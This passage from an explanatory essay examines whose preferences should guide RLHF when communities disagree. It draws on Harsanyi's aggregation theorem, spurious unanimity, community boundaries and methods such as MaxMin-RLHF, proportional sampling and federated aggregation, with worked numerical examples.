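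Arena has many more votes, and language can serve as a rough community label. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that Arena also collects far more comparisons for some models than for others. That imbalance can cause a reversal only if the mix of languages also differs from one model to another. The smaller languages may have too few comparisons linking the models to rank them at all. Moondra and colleagues describe a group of Italian creative-writing votes in which one comparison was between two models and another was between two different models. The fitted scores still ranked all four, although nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

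These datasets could reveal a reversal between models. Community Alignment is the most promising for finding a reversal between individual answers, because at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. A tester could hold out those prompts and look for pairs of answers, A and B, where a majority in every community prefers A. The tester would then train a separate reward model on each community's remaining data and another on the pooled remaining data. There would be a reversal if every community's model ranked A above B but the pooled model ranked B above A.

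With ten people split between two communities, each community has only five, so a reversal on any single pair would not be convincing. The tester would need to count reversals over many pairs and retrain the pooled model several times to rule out ordinary training error. Annotators also wrote many of the prompts, and confounding is most likely when they do. Comparing a reward model trained on those prompts with one trained only on the assigned prompts would show whether letting people choose their own questions makes reversals more common.

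## Whose preferences should decide, the community's or everyone's?

Better data could show exactly where communities disagree, but a developer would still have to decide whose preferences to follow. That choice depends partly on why the developer is consulting people.

### What are the annotators' judgments for?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

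In the *extension* role, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every answer. A designer who disagrees with an annotator can overrule the judgment. InstructGPT's researchers, for example, wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

A judgment in the *evidence* role gives designers a reason to change their minds about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about a community's standards, such as what its members find offensive.

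In the *authority* role, an annotator's judgment counts because of who made it, whether or not it is correct. A random, representative group of annotators can act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the developer has agreed to follow.

Coyne matches these roles to different questions. The last column adds what each match implies for the choice of target.

| Question | Role | Whose judgments matter |
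|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People who know, whatever their community |
| Is it offensive to repeat certain words from a popular song? | Evidence about standards | The community whose standards are at issue |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A representative sample of the people affected |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | The designers |

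Coyne recommends collecting data separately for each kind of question, since a method that suits one role for annotators can undermine another. For example, removing annotators who often disagree with the rest makes sense if disagreement means error, but not if the developer recruited them to represent a minority. Coyne also warns developers who kept control against claiming that the public decided, because this appears to shift responsibility for any harm.

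The framework narrows the choice of target but doesn't settle it. A random sample of Americans and a random sample of Texans are both representative, and Coyne's account of authority doesn't establish which should decide. People can also disagree about which row of the table a question belongs in. Whether an answer is harmful might be a matter of fact, local standards or policy, and how it is classified largely determines who should decide.

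### The case for the community

Lin and Wei's argument for community-level alignment was mostly practical, but there are also moral arguments. Coyne bases one on local knowledge, drawing on standpoint epistemology, a philosophical tradition which holds that often only people in a particular social position can foresee how a decision will harm them. For example, members of a religious minority may recognise a phrase as a slur when everyone else reads it as harmless. If they make up 5% of the annotators, pooling lets people who don't recognise the slur outvote them.

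This is a reason to listen to the community, but not necessarily to let it decide. Once a few members have explained the slur, a developer can remove it from the answers everyone gets. Coyne notes that a developer looking for harms needs a diverse group of annotators more than a proportionally representative one.

Another argument for letting the community decide is based on self-government. Majority rule gives the losers some reason to accept the result, particularly if they have a fair chance of winning on other issues. A community that differs from the majority on religion, family and politics may lose every time, which gives it less reason to accept a pooled decision, even if the count was fair. The usual reply is that self-government covers only a community's own affairs, and a model's answers can affect people outside the community.

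### The case for everyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for counting everyone equally. Imagine choosing between two societies without knowing who you will be, with the same chance of being each person. If you maximise your expected utility, you will choose the society with the higher average utility:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\big(U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n\big)$$

Here $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility and $n$ is the number of people. Community boundaries play no part in the calculation.

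The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion. He denied that people behind such a "veil of ignorance" should assign themselves equal chances of being anyone, and argued that they should make the worst-off position as good as possible. Applied to communities, that reasoning would favour the one the model serves worst. The thought experiment therefore supports impartiality more clearly than it supports averaging.

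Effects on outsiders are a stronger reason to consult the whole population. Even Gârbacea, who wants models to learn individual preferences, would keep factual accuracy, safety limits and protection of third parties the same for everyone. Tone and level of detail could vary because they mainly affect the user. Shared standards also make a model easier to audit.

Communities disagree about what harms outsiders, which makes it hard to agree on universal limits. A community that regards blasphemy as an injury will want more limits than one that doesn't. Gârbacea proposes setting them through open deliberation and procedures that people can contest, as legal systems do. That is reasonable, but someone must still decide who takes part.

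### The case for the individual

Gârbacea points out that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. Suppose people split 60–40 on each of three independent questions of style. An answer that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of people, and with ten such questions the figure is 0.6%. The same arithmetic applies within a community.

Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, one that helps some people and hurts nobody, and cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. The claim is plausible for tone but weaker for politics or religion, where a model that learns what users believe could manipulate them or keep them from reconsidering. Gârbacea takes these risks seriously but replies that standard models influence people too. In one cited study, the number of essays that stayed neutral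 on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after extensive use of language models. Using the models had this effect, but pooled preferences may not be the cause.

A better reason to consider communities' preferences is that some standards belong to groups. For example, no one person can decide what counts as polite at a funeral, even though each person can decide whether to be offended.

### Harsanyi's theorem

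Harsanyi also had an argument that doesn't require anyone to imagine being someone else. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it, the social aggregation theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences maximise expected utility.
- Society's preferences do too, using the same probabilities.
- Society respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is society, and if some people prefer one and nobody prefers the other, society prefers it too.

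Social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, where the weights $a_i$ are positive and $b$ is a constant:

$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n + b$$

In the proof, social utility can depend only on individual utilities, because society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. A coin flip between two options is worth the average of the two, both to each person and to society. Social utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant, since only functions of that form always preserve these averages.

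To see what goes wrong with another rule, suppose that society values each outcome by its worst-off member. Option X gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives them 0.4 each. Society prefers Z to a coin flip between X and Y, because the flip always leaves somebody with 0. But each person expects 0.5 from the flip and would rather take it. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that an AI serving everyone should maximise a weighted sum, since otherwise it could make a choice that everyone considers worse. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.)

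Some people would instead give up one of the conditions. With equal weights, a model that always gives community 1's answer can have the same social utility as one that flips a coin between two communities' answers. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a coin flip is better in such cases because it gives both sides a chance, and concluded that society shouldn't have to maximise expected utility. Harsanyi replied that people had already faced an equal gamble over who they would be, in "the great lottery of life". This may not persuade a community that knows the model always gives the other community's answer.

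The theorem also doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences get. Counting each person equally satisfies it, and so does counting each community equally. If two communities have 100 and 900 members, counting the communities equally makes each member of the smaller one count nine times as much as each member of the larger one. So the theorem supports combining preferences consistently, and people who want extra protection for minorities can accept it.

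The economist Amartya Sen also objected that these utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well off they are. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) defends Harsanyi on this point. It starts with a separate ranking of risk-free options by total utility and shows that anyone who meets the theorem's conditions must use a weighted version of that total.

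### Why the weights have to stay fixed

With fixed weights, society's preference for A over B is

$$W(A) - W(B) = \sum_i a_i\big(U_i(A) - U_i(B)\big)$$

If everyone prefers A, every term is positive, and so is the sum. The sum is also positive if every community prefers A, provided that each community ranks answers by the weighted utility of its own members. If communities decide by majority vote instead, the sum can be negative even when every community prefers A, because a few members who strongly oppose A can outweigh many who mildly prefer it.

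Pooling can reverse a preference that everyone shares if the weights depend on the option. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines that Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while Bob values them at 100 and 150. Both prefer the breast cancer cure. But if Bob's opinion counts double on prostate cancer and Alice's counts double on breast cancer, the prostate cancer cure wins by 210 to 180. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, uneven exposure had the same effect because it gave each community more influence on one answer's record than on the other's.

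Weights that vary by issue can also cause trouble across a whole set of decisions, even when both options in each decision get the same weights. Suppose a developer gives each community three times as much say on the issue it knows best:

| Proposed change | Effect on community 1 | Effect on community 2 | Weights | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | +1 | −2 | 3 to 1 | +1 |
| Issue 2 | −2 | +1 | 1 to 3 | +1 |
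| Both | −1 | −1 | | |

Both changes pass, and both communities end up worse off than if the developer had done nothing. No fixed pair of weights would allow both changes, since community 1 would have to count more than twice as much as community 2 and also less than half as much.

This is a problem for the argument from local knowledge. A developer can safely use what a community knows to better estimate how each answer affects people, but giving the community extra voting weight for that knowledge can produce results that no community wants.

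### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose a developer asks a devout community and a secular one whether a model should discuss religion openly with teenagers. The devout community expects these conversations to make teenagers more religious and the secular one expects the opposite, so they don't use the same probabilities.

| | Chance of E | Value if E | Value if not E | Expected value |
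|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −3 | +0.6 |
| Community 2 | 0.1 | −3 | +1 | +0.6 |
| Average beliefs and values | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |

Both communities support the policy because each expects teenagers to adopt its view. Only one can be right, so whether or not E happens, one community gains 1 and the other loses 3. The average is therefore −1 at any probability of E.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life, while others want it because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without threatening tradition.

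Such cases undermine the theorem. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their values, society can't maximise expected utility and also respect every preference they share. With two people and two possible events, the weighted sum contains four products of a belief and a value. Society needs to rewrite these products using one set of beliefs and one set of values, which is generally possible only if the two people share their beliefs or their values.

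Balanced sampling and a flexible reward model wouldn't help here. Annotators in both communities would choose open discussion, and the reward model would correctly learn that everyone prefers it. A developer could discover the problem only by asking people what they expect to happen and how they would feel about it.

### When may a developer override an agreement?

Economists have proposed several tests for agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong's *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014) rejects an option if it lowers total welfare under every reasonable belief, usually meaning any mixture of the beliefs that the people involved hold. In its example, two economists bet $100 on whether a pillow contains natural down, which one thinks is 90% likely and the other 10%. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner pays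 $50 to replace it. Each expects to gain $35, but together they are certain to lose $50. The policy on discussing religion fails the test for the same reason.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, ask whether any single belief would lead everyone to support a policy. In the religion example, community 1 supports the policy only if the chance of E is above 75%, and community 2 only if it is below 25%, so no single belief would lead both to support it.

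But differing beliefs are often harmless. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a founder who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but can't afford to risk her own money. An investor gives it a 30% chance and funds it for half the profit. The deal would suit both even if they agreed on the odds. It also passes the stricter test that Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues propose in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, which requires everyone to prefer the option under each person's belief.

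These tests are attractive because a developer can apply them without claiming to know who is right, but they don't always give an answer. If one of the bettors thought the pillow was probably poisonous, so that destroying it would benefit the public, the bet would raise total welfare under that person's belief and lower it under the other's. Brunnermeier and colleagues' test would then give no answer. Their test also requires a developer to compare gains and losses between people, which ordinary comparison data don't record.

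Before overriding anyone, a developer could share each community's information with the others and ask for their preferences again. Mongin and Pivato show why this matters with an example of three possibilities, which start with chances of 49%, 2% and 49%. One person learns that the third is false, and another learns that the first is false. Each now gives the second possibility about a 4% chance, and so does every mixture of their beliefs, even though their combined evidence proves it true. Both might therefore support a policy that fails only if the second possibility is true. Testing the policy against mixtures of their beliefs wouldn't reveal the mistake, but they would discover it if they told each other what they had learned.

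How much the annotators' agreement should count also depends on their role. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the unanimity principle is "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. Preferences might determine what should happen, as in a democracy, and what is good for each person might determine what is good overall, but these are separate claims. If annotators are giving evidence about welfare, their agreement loses its force when it depends on contradictory beliefs. If they have the authority to decide, they may be entitled to make a decision that turns out badly. Mongin similarly accepts that spurious agreement is a problem in voting but probably not a reason to abandon democratic rule.

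Mongin goes further and rejects agreement that people reach for opposite reasons, even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group welcomes the first effect and dislikes the second, the other group feels the reverse, and both think the bridge worthwhile overall. Overriding them is much harder to defend in this case, because nobody is mistaken and each group will get a result it prefers to no bridge.

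A developer therefore has the strongest case for overriding an agreement between communities when it asked for evidence about welfare, the policy does harm under every plausible belief, and the communities would withdraw their support if they heard each other's reasons. If they still agree after hearing those reasons, a developer who overrules them is probably just substituting its own opinion for theirs.

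### Who draws the boundaries?

Every argument for letting each community's preferences decide depends on somebody having defined the communities. Redrawing their boundaries can change the result even when a developer averages the communities' percentages instead of giving each community one vote.

A good reason to be wary of giving each community equal weight is that the result can depend on how the developer divides people into communities. Suppose communities X and Y have 200 members each, and 70% of X and 35% of Y prefer answer A to answer B. With equal weight per community, A wins with 52.5%. If the developer splits Y into two communities of 100, each still 35% in favour of A, the average falls to 46.7% and B wins. A survey designer could make such a split by replacing "Protestant" with "Baptist" and "Methodist". Counting people equally gives A 52.5% under either division.

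Overlapping membership creates a similar problem. For example, two communities might have 100 members between them, of whom 55 prefer option A and 45 prefer option B. If 20 of B's supporters belong to both communities and everyone else belongs to one, adding the two communities' votes gives B a 65–55 lead. Splitting each double member's vote in half corrects the total, but it treats that person as half a member of each community.

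Minorities within communities are a harder problem, because protecting a community can leave some of its own members unprotected. Suppose 70 people in a community of 100 want a model to advise young women to accept the husbands their parents choose, and the 30 who object are mostly young women. If the wider population sides with the 30, aligning the model to everyone's pooled preferences protects them and aligning it to the community's preferences doesn't, so the argument for protecting minorities supports both approaches.

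Letting individuals opt out of their community's preferences would help. Gârbacea wants users to be able to inspect, correct and override the preferences a model has inferred about them, and a developer could extend that right to preferences inferred from community membership. This wouldn't help someone whose family controls their account.

A developer can at least check whether a conclusion depends on how people are divided into communities. If a majority in every community prefers A to B and each person has one vote, A also wins overall, so no other division of the same people could give B a majority in every community. If the conclusion changes when the developer groups people by age instead of region, the developer needs a separate argument for choosing one grouping over the other.

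If a developer fixes the list of communities before looking at the results, as Brodkey and colleagues do in their theory, it can't draw the boundaries to get a convenient answer, but the boundaries may still be unfair. For evidence about what is offensive, the relevant community is the people who share a standard of offensiveness, while for a binding decision it is the people who will have to live with the result. If a model has users in nearly every country, no existing electorate matches that second group.

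## How can one shared model treat communities more evenly?

A developer who has drawn up a list of communities still has to decide how one model should divide its answers among them. Suppose a majority of 80% values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.4, while a minority of 20% values A at 0 and B at 0.9. If the model gives A with probability $p$, members of the majority average $0.4 + 0.6p$ and members of the minority average $0.9(1-p)$. Without a drift penalty, four objectives lead to four different policies:

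| Objective | How often the model gives A | Majority | Minority | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average, counting each person once | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Highest average, counting each community once | 0% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best result for the worst-off community | 33% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| In proportion to first choices | 80% | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Switching from B to A means each member of the majority gains 0.6 and each member of the minority loses 0.9. The majority has four times as many people, so always giving A produces the highest average per person. Standard RLHF with a light drift penalty does much the same, and so does Nash learning, because 80% of people prefer A. If each community counts equally, B is better, because the minority's loss is larger than the majority's gain.

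The worst-off community does best when both communities are equally well off, which happens at $p = 1/3$. Neither fixed answer achieves this, as always giving B would leave the majority with 0.40. The majority loses much less under proportional sampling than when the model always gives B (0.12 instead of 0.40), but the minority gains little.

With only two answers, all these policies trade the majority's welfare for the minority's at the same rate. The majority loses 2.67 units for every unit the minority gains, because $0.8 \times 0.6$ is 2.67 times $0.2 \times 0.9$. The objectives differ only in how much welfare they trade.

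Making the annotator pool more representative gives a more accurate average, but it doesn't avoid the choice, because the average still favours A. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights annotators by how likely a lottery for a representative panel would be to pick them, and reports an improvement over weighting all annotators equally. This would help if 95% of annotators but only 80% of the population belonged to the majority. The method needs annotators' demographic details.

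### Training for the worst-off community

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that produced the short, positive film reviews described earlier, aims for the third row of the table. Chakraborty and colleagues designed it for data without community labels:

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and sets up one reward model for each.
2. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model gives that person's recorded choices the highest probability.
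3. Each reward model trains on the choices of its own group. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups stop changing.
4. The policy writes answers, and every reward model scores them. The next update raises the reward of whichever group has the lowest average score. This step repeats until training ends.

In the example, a policy that starts with an even split between A and B gives the majority 0.70 and the minority 0.45, so the first updates shift it toward B. Once A's share falls below one third, the majority becomes the worst-off group and the updates shift the policy back toward A. A's share therefore hovers around one third during training.

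This assumes that one group's score of 0.45 is lower than another's 0.70. Comparisons can't establish that, because a Bradley–Terry fit determines only the differences between scores within each group. Adding 0.5 to both of the minority's scores would fit its choices equally well, but the method would then give A two thirds of the time, and adding 1 would make it always give A.

The developer therefore has to choose a zero point for each group. They could measure how much each group loses compared with getting its favourite answer, which leads to giving A 40% of the time. Or they could measure how much each group gains over the starting model. If that model gives A and B equally often, any change hurts one group, so the best policy is to change nothing. Both options are reasonable, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help the developer choose between them.

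Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open model, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators from three pairs of opposed groups. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the original model, as judged by each group in the pair. In the last column, the group listed first supplied ten times as much data as the other.

| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal data | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
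|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary-level and PhD-level answers | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| Second pair | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| Third pair | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from evenly split groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. All but one of its leads there are under 3 points, and each of the 50 test prompts is worth 2 points. The sorting step put every annotator in the right group after four rounds, but GPT-4 followed opposite instructions for the two groups, which made them easy to tell apart.

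### Learning what a small community wants

If each group has its own reward model, a small group provides little data to train its model. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the two groups equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

Their alternative lets groups share what they have in common. The reward model passes each answer through a layer $F$ that measures a few traits, such as brevity, and each group $g$ has its own weights $w_g$ on those traits:

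$$r_g(y) = \langle F w_g,\, x_y \rangle$$

Everyone's comparisons train $F$, but only a group's own comparisons train its weights $w_g$. With two traits, as in the film-review experiment, a small group's comparisons have to determine only two weights instead of one for every feature. The policy step still helps the worst-off group. The method requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to, which a developer could get from MaxMin-RLHF's sorting step.

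The experiments compared separate and shared reward models on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics and single-turn dialogue. For film reviews, the majority wanted brevity and the minority wanted a mix of positivity and brevity. For school mathematics, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted short ones and the minority mostly wanted step-by-step explanations. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks.

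| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate | Reviews, shared | Mathematics, separate | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Training on the groups' true preferences would have given the minority scores of 0.81 on reviews and 0.42 on mathematics, so both methods fell well short. Sharing helped most when the minority was tiny. In mathematics, sharing hurt the minority when it reached 15%, perhaps because it then had enough data to learn its preferences without being tied to the majority's traits. But the shared model's mathematics score also fell as the minority grew, which extra data shouldn't cause, so part of the pattern may be due to variation between training runs.

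Both tasks also suited the method because the two groups in each had a trait in common. Mukherjee and colleagues claim too much in their theory, that every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. If a group supplied no comparisons, nobody could learn its weights, however much data there was from other groups.

### Answering in proportion without knowing the groups

Kim and colleagues aim for the last row of the opening table, using only anonymous comparisons. As the earlier discussion of random dictatorship showed, such comparisons can't reveal exactly how many people rank each answer first. But they do set a ceiling. People who rank an answer first choose it over every rival, so their share of the population can't exceed the answer's lowest win share. The method calculates this ceiling $u_i$ for each answer and gives answers in proportion to the ceilings:

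$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example, A's ceiling is 80% and B's is 20%, so the model gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The method also works on the earlier colour ballots, where the lowest win shares (40% for red, 60% for blue and zero for green) exactly match the shares of people who rank each colour first.

The ceilings can also add up to more than 100%. In the earlier example of two opposed communities that both rank a compromise second, each of the three answers has a ceiling of 50%, so the model gives each one a third of the time. Each community's favourite therefore appears two thirds as often as its support would justify.

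In general, an answer gets at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its proportional share. Any two answers' ceilings add up to at most 1, because their win shares against each other do. The ceilings of $M$ answers therefore total at most $M/2$, which guarantees each answer at least $2/M$ of its share. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than that for every population. This guarantee is 20% of an answer's share when there are ten answers and close to zero when there are thousands. But a developer can calculate the actual sum of the ceilings from the data, and it's often much smaller than $M/2$, which makes the guarantee stronger.

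In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the films the method chose beat a randomly drawn film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. But the method chose every film at least 49% as often as people ranked it first, whereas each of the other methods never chose some people's favourite.

The difference was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. With groups that wanted different writing styles, their method gave the worst-represented group 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under direct preference optimisation. The two methods had similar win rates against the original model (84.0% and 84.8%). With groups that wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-represented group got 14% and 13% of its proportional share, respectively. GPT-4.1 classified each output by the group it suited, so classification errors could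 have hidden a larger effect.

A developer can adjust how closely the model follows the proportions. Multiplying each $u_i$ by $e^{\kappa u_i}$ shifts probability towards widely supported answers as $\kappa$ increases. At $\kappa = 5$, the model in the example would give A 99% of the time. Some compromise like this is unavoidable because a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner can't also guarantee every answer a fraction of its share.

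Halpern and colleagues describe another approach that doesn't need group labels. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the recorded split on each pair of answers. For each prompt, the system can then pick one of those reward models at random and answer with a policy based on it.

Proportional rules are harder to manipulate than rules that depend on how much people care. Under the worst-off rule, the majority could raise A's share from 33% to 47% by claiming to value B at 0 instead of 0.4. Exact proportionality gives nobody a reason to lie, because the lottery uses a person's report only when it draws that person, so it is best to name one's true favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that one model can reproduce the average effect of such a lottery, but warns that the model can impose a weak majority preference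 even when this greatly harms a minority. If the majority in the example valued B at 0.95, B would nearly satisfy everyone, yet the model would still give A 80% of the time.

Proportionality also does badly when people have different favourites but agree on a second choice. Suppose 100 people each have a favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all value the same compromise at 0.9. Sampling from first choices never gives the compromise, so the average person gets 0.01. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the worst-case loss from such sampling can grow in proportion to the number of answers. Kim and colleagues' method does better because it uses ceilings, which are 99% for the compromise and 1% for each favourite. The model therefore gives the compromise about half the time, and the average person gets about 0.45.

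### Letting each community score the answers

Communities may be unwilling to share their members' judgments. In federated RLHF, a central server sends the model's answers to every community, and each community scores them using its own data and returns only the scores. The server then combines the scores into a single reward for each answer.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared several ways of doing this. Applied to the example, they give surprising results:

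- *Average* counts each community once. A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.65, so the model learns to give B.
- *Minimum* gives each answer its lowest score from any community. A scores 0 and B scores 0.40, so the model again learns to give B. The majority ends up with 0.40, less than the 0.60 that MaxMin-RLHF could give both communities. MaxMin-RLHF averages each community's scores over all the policy's answers before it looks for the lowest, so it can recognise the value of a mixture.
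- *Maximum* uses the highest score. A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.90, so the model learns to give A.

They also proposed an adaptive rule, which Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, developed further. The server keeps a running average $h_g$ of each community's past scores, and gives communities with lower averages more weight:

$$\text{reward}(y) = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g(y)}\Big), \qquad \alpha_g \propto e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}$$

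A community whose average score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight. With many communities, the weights are small and the formula is close to a weighted average. If the communities' scores are almost equal, the server switches to a plain average. In the example, training would balance when the model gave A about 32% of the time, which is very near the best result for the worst-off community.

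In the experiments, the model had to predict how popular each answer to an opinion survey question was, or rank the answers by popularity. Each community scored how well the result matched its members' opinions. In the 2025 study, the communities were countries and the model was Gemma-2-2B. When training used Borda-style scores, the study's results table shows plain averaging with the best ranking score for the worst-served country, at 0.47, followed by the adaptive rule at 0.45 and the minimum at 0.44. The study's text, however, states that the adaptive rule scored best on this measure.

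The adaptive rule did better in *APPA*, which tested three small models on countries and on American demographic groups. The table gives the worst-served group's score on the ranking task.

| Groups and model | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
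| American groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| American groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| American groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline gain of 28% over averaging comes from the first row. For the American groups, the adaptive rule and the minimum perform almost equally well, although the adaptive rule had the higher average across groups with all three models.

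These tests were fairly easy. According to the 2025 study, its survey may be relatively easy to align across countries, and predicting opinions allows more compromise than choosing between A and B. A small model called PluralLLM stood in for each group in both training and testing, so the scores measure agreement with its predictions rather than real people's satisfaction.

### When a community is tiny, noisy or wrongly drawn

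The worst-off rule ignores community size. If the minority in the example were 1% of the population instead of 20%, the model would still give A only a third of the time. For each person who gained 0.60, ninety-nine would lose 0.40, and average welfare would fall from 0.99 to 0.60. Proportional sampling would give B 1% of the time, which would barely reduce the majority's welfare but leave the minority with only 0.009. A developer could compromise by maximising average welfare while keeping every community at or above a chosen floor. With a floor of 0.30, the model would give A two thirds of the time and the majority would get 0.80.

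Noise can give a community too much influence. If members of the minority choose erratically, a Bradley–Terry fit will move their scores for A and B closer together, say to 0 and 0.1. The minority then looks like the worst-off community whatever the model does, so MaxMin-RLHF would always give B, even though the evidence that the minority prefers B is now much weaker. Noise also inflates the influence of small groups under proportional methods, but by less. If everyone picks the answer they like less one time in ten, B's win share rises from 20% to 26%.

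Badly drawn groups can remove the protection altogether. Suppose the sorting step produces two groups that each contain the same 80–20 mixture as the population. Both groups would value A at 0.80 and B at 0.50, so the worst-off rule would always give A. Splitting a community into identical parts doesn't change the result of the worst-off rule, though it can change an average that counts each community once. But a small faction with unusual preferences could gain a great deal by getting a developer to recognise it as a separate community.

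Grouping annotators by preference may help even when the groups are inaccurate. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 annotators, split equally between those who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers. A clustering algorithm scored 0.44 at recovering these groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Separate reward models for the recovered groups predicted 68% of choices correctly, compared with 47% for a single reward model, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. However, the single model was a weak baseline because it did worse than guessing, and the researchers didn't train a policy.

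## What is gained and lost by answering each community differently?

A model that knows which community a user belongs to doesn't have to divide its answers between communities. In the simplest case, from Brodkey and colleagues, half of all users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. If a model gives everyone A with probability $p$, average welfare is

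$$\tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,(1-p) = \tfrac12$$

whatever $p$ is. A group-conditioned policy, which may answer differently depending on the user's communities, can give all users their favourite and raise average welfare to 1. In the 80–20 example from the previous section, such a policy would give the majority 1.00 and the minority 0.90. The average would be 0.98, while the best single policy manages 0.80.

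### Users who belong to several communities

A developer can run Nash learning separately on each community if the communities don't overlap. If they do, separate training might give a Brazilian nurse one lottery as a nurse and a different one as a Brazilian, and splitting users by every combination of memberships leaves too little data for each group.

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. It works on a single prompt with a fixed list of candidate answers, and repeats four steps:

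1. A user arrives, and the algorithm looks up the user's groups.
2. It mixes those groups' lotteries, with more influence for groups that have larger weights.
3. The user compares two answers, one drawn from the mixture and the other drawn at random from the rest.
4. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner, within the drift limit. A group's weight rises if its lottery favoured the winner more than the mixture did, and falls if it favoured the winner less.

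Suppose the nurses' lottery gives A 80% of the time, the Brazilians' lottery gives A 20% of the time, and their weights are equal, so the mixture gives A and B 50% each. A Brazilian nurse picks A over B. The winner, A, scores 0.5, the probability that the mixture gave to B, and B scores −0.5. The nurses' lottery therefore scores $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ and gains weight, while the Brazilians' lottery scores −0.3 and loses the same amount. Over many rounds, a group's lottery gains influence if it does better than the mixtures its members have been getting.

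The final policy averages the mixtures from every round. To answer a new user, the system can pick a past round at random and draw an answer from that round's mixture for the user's groups.

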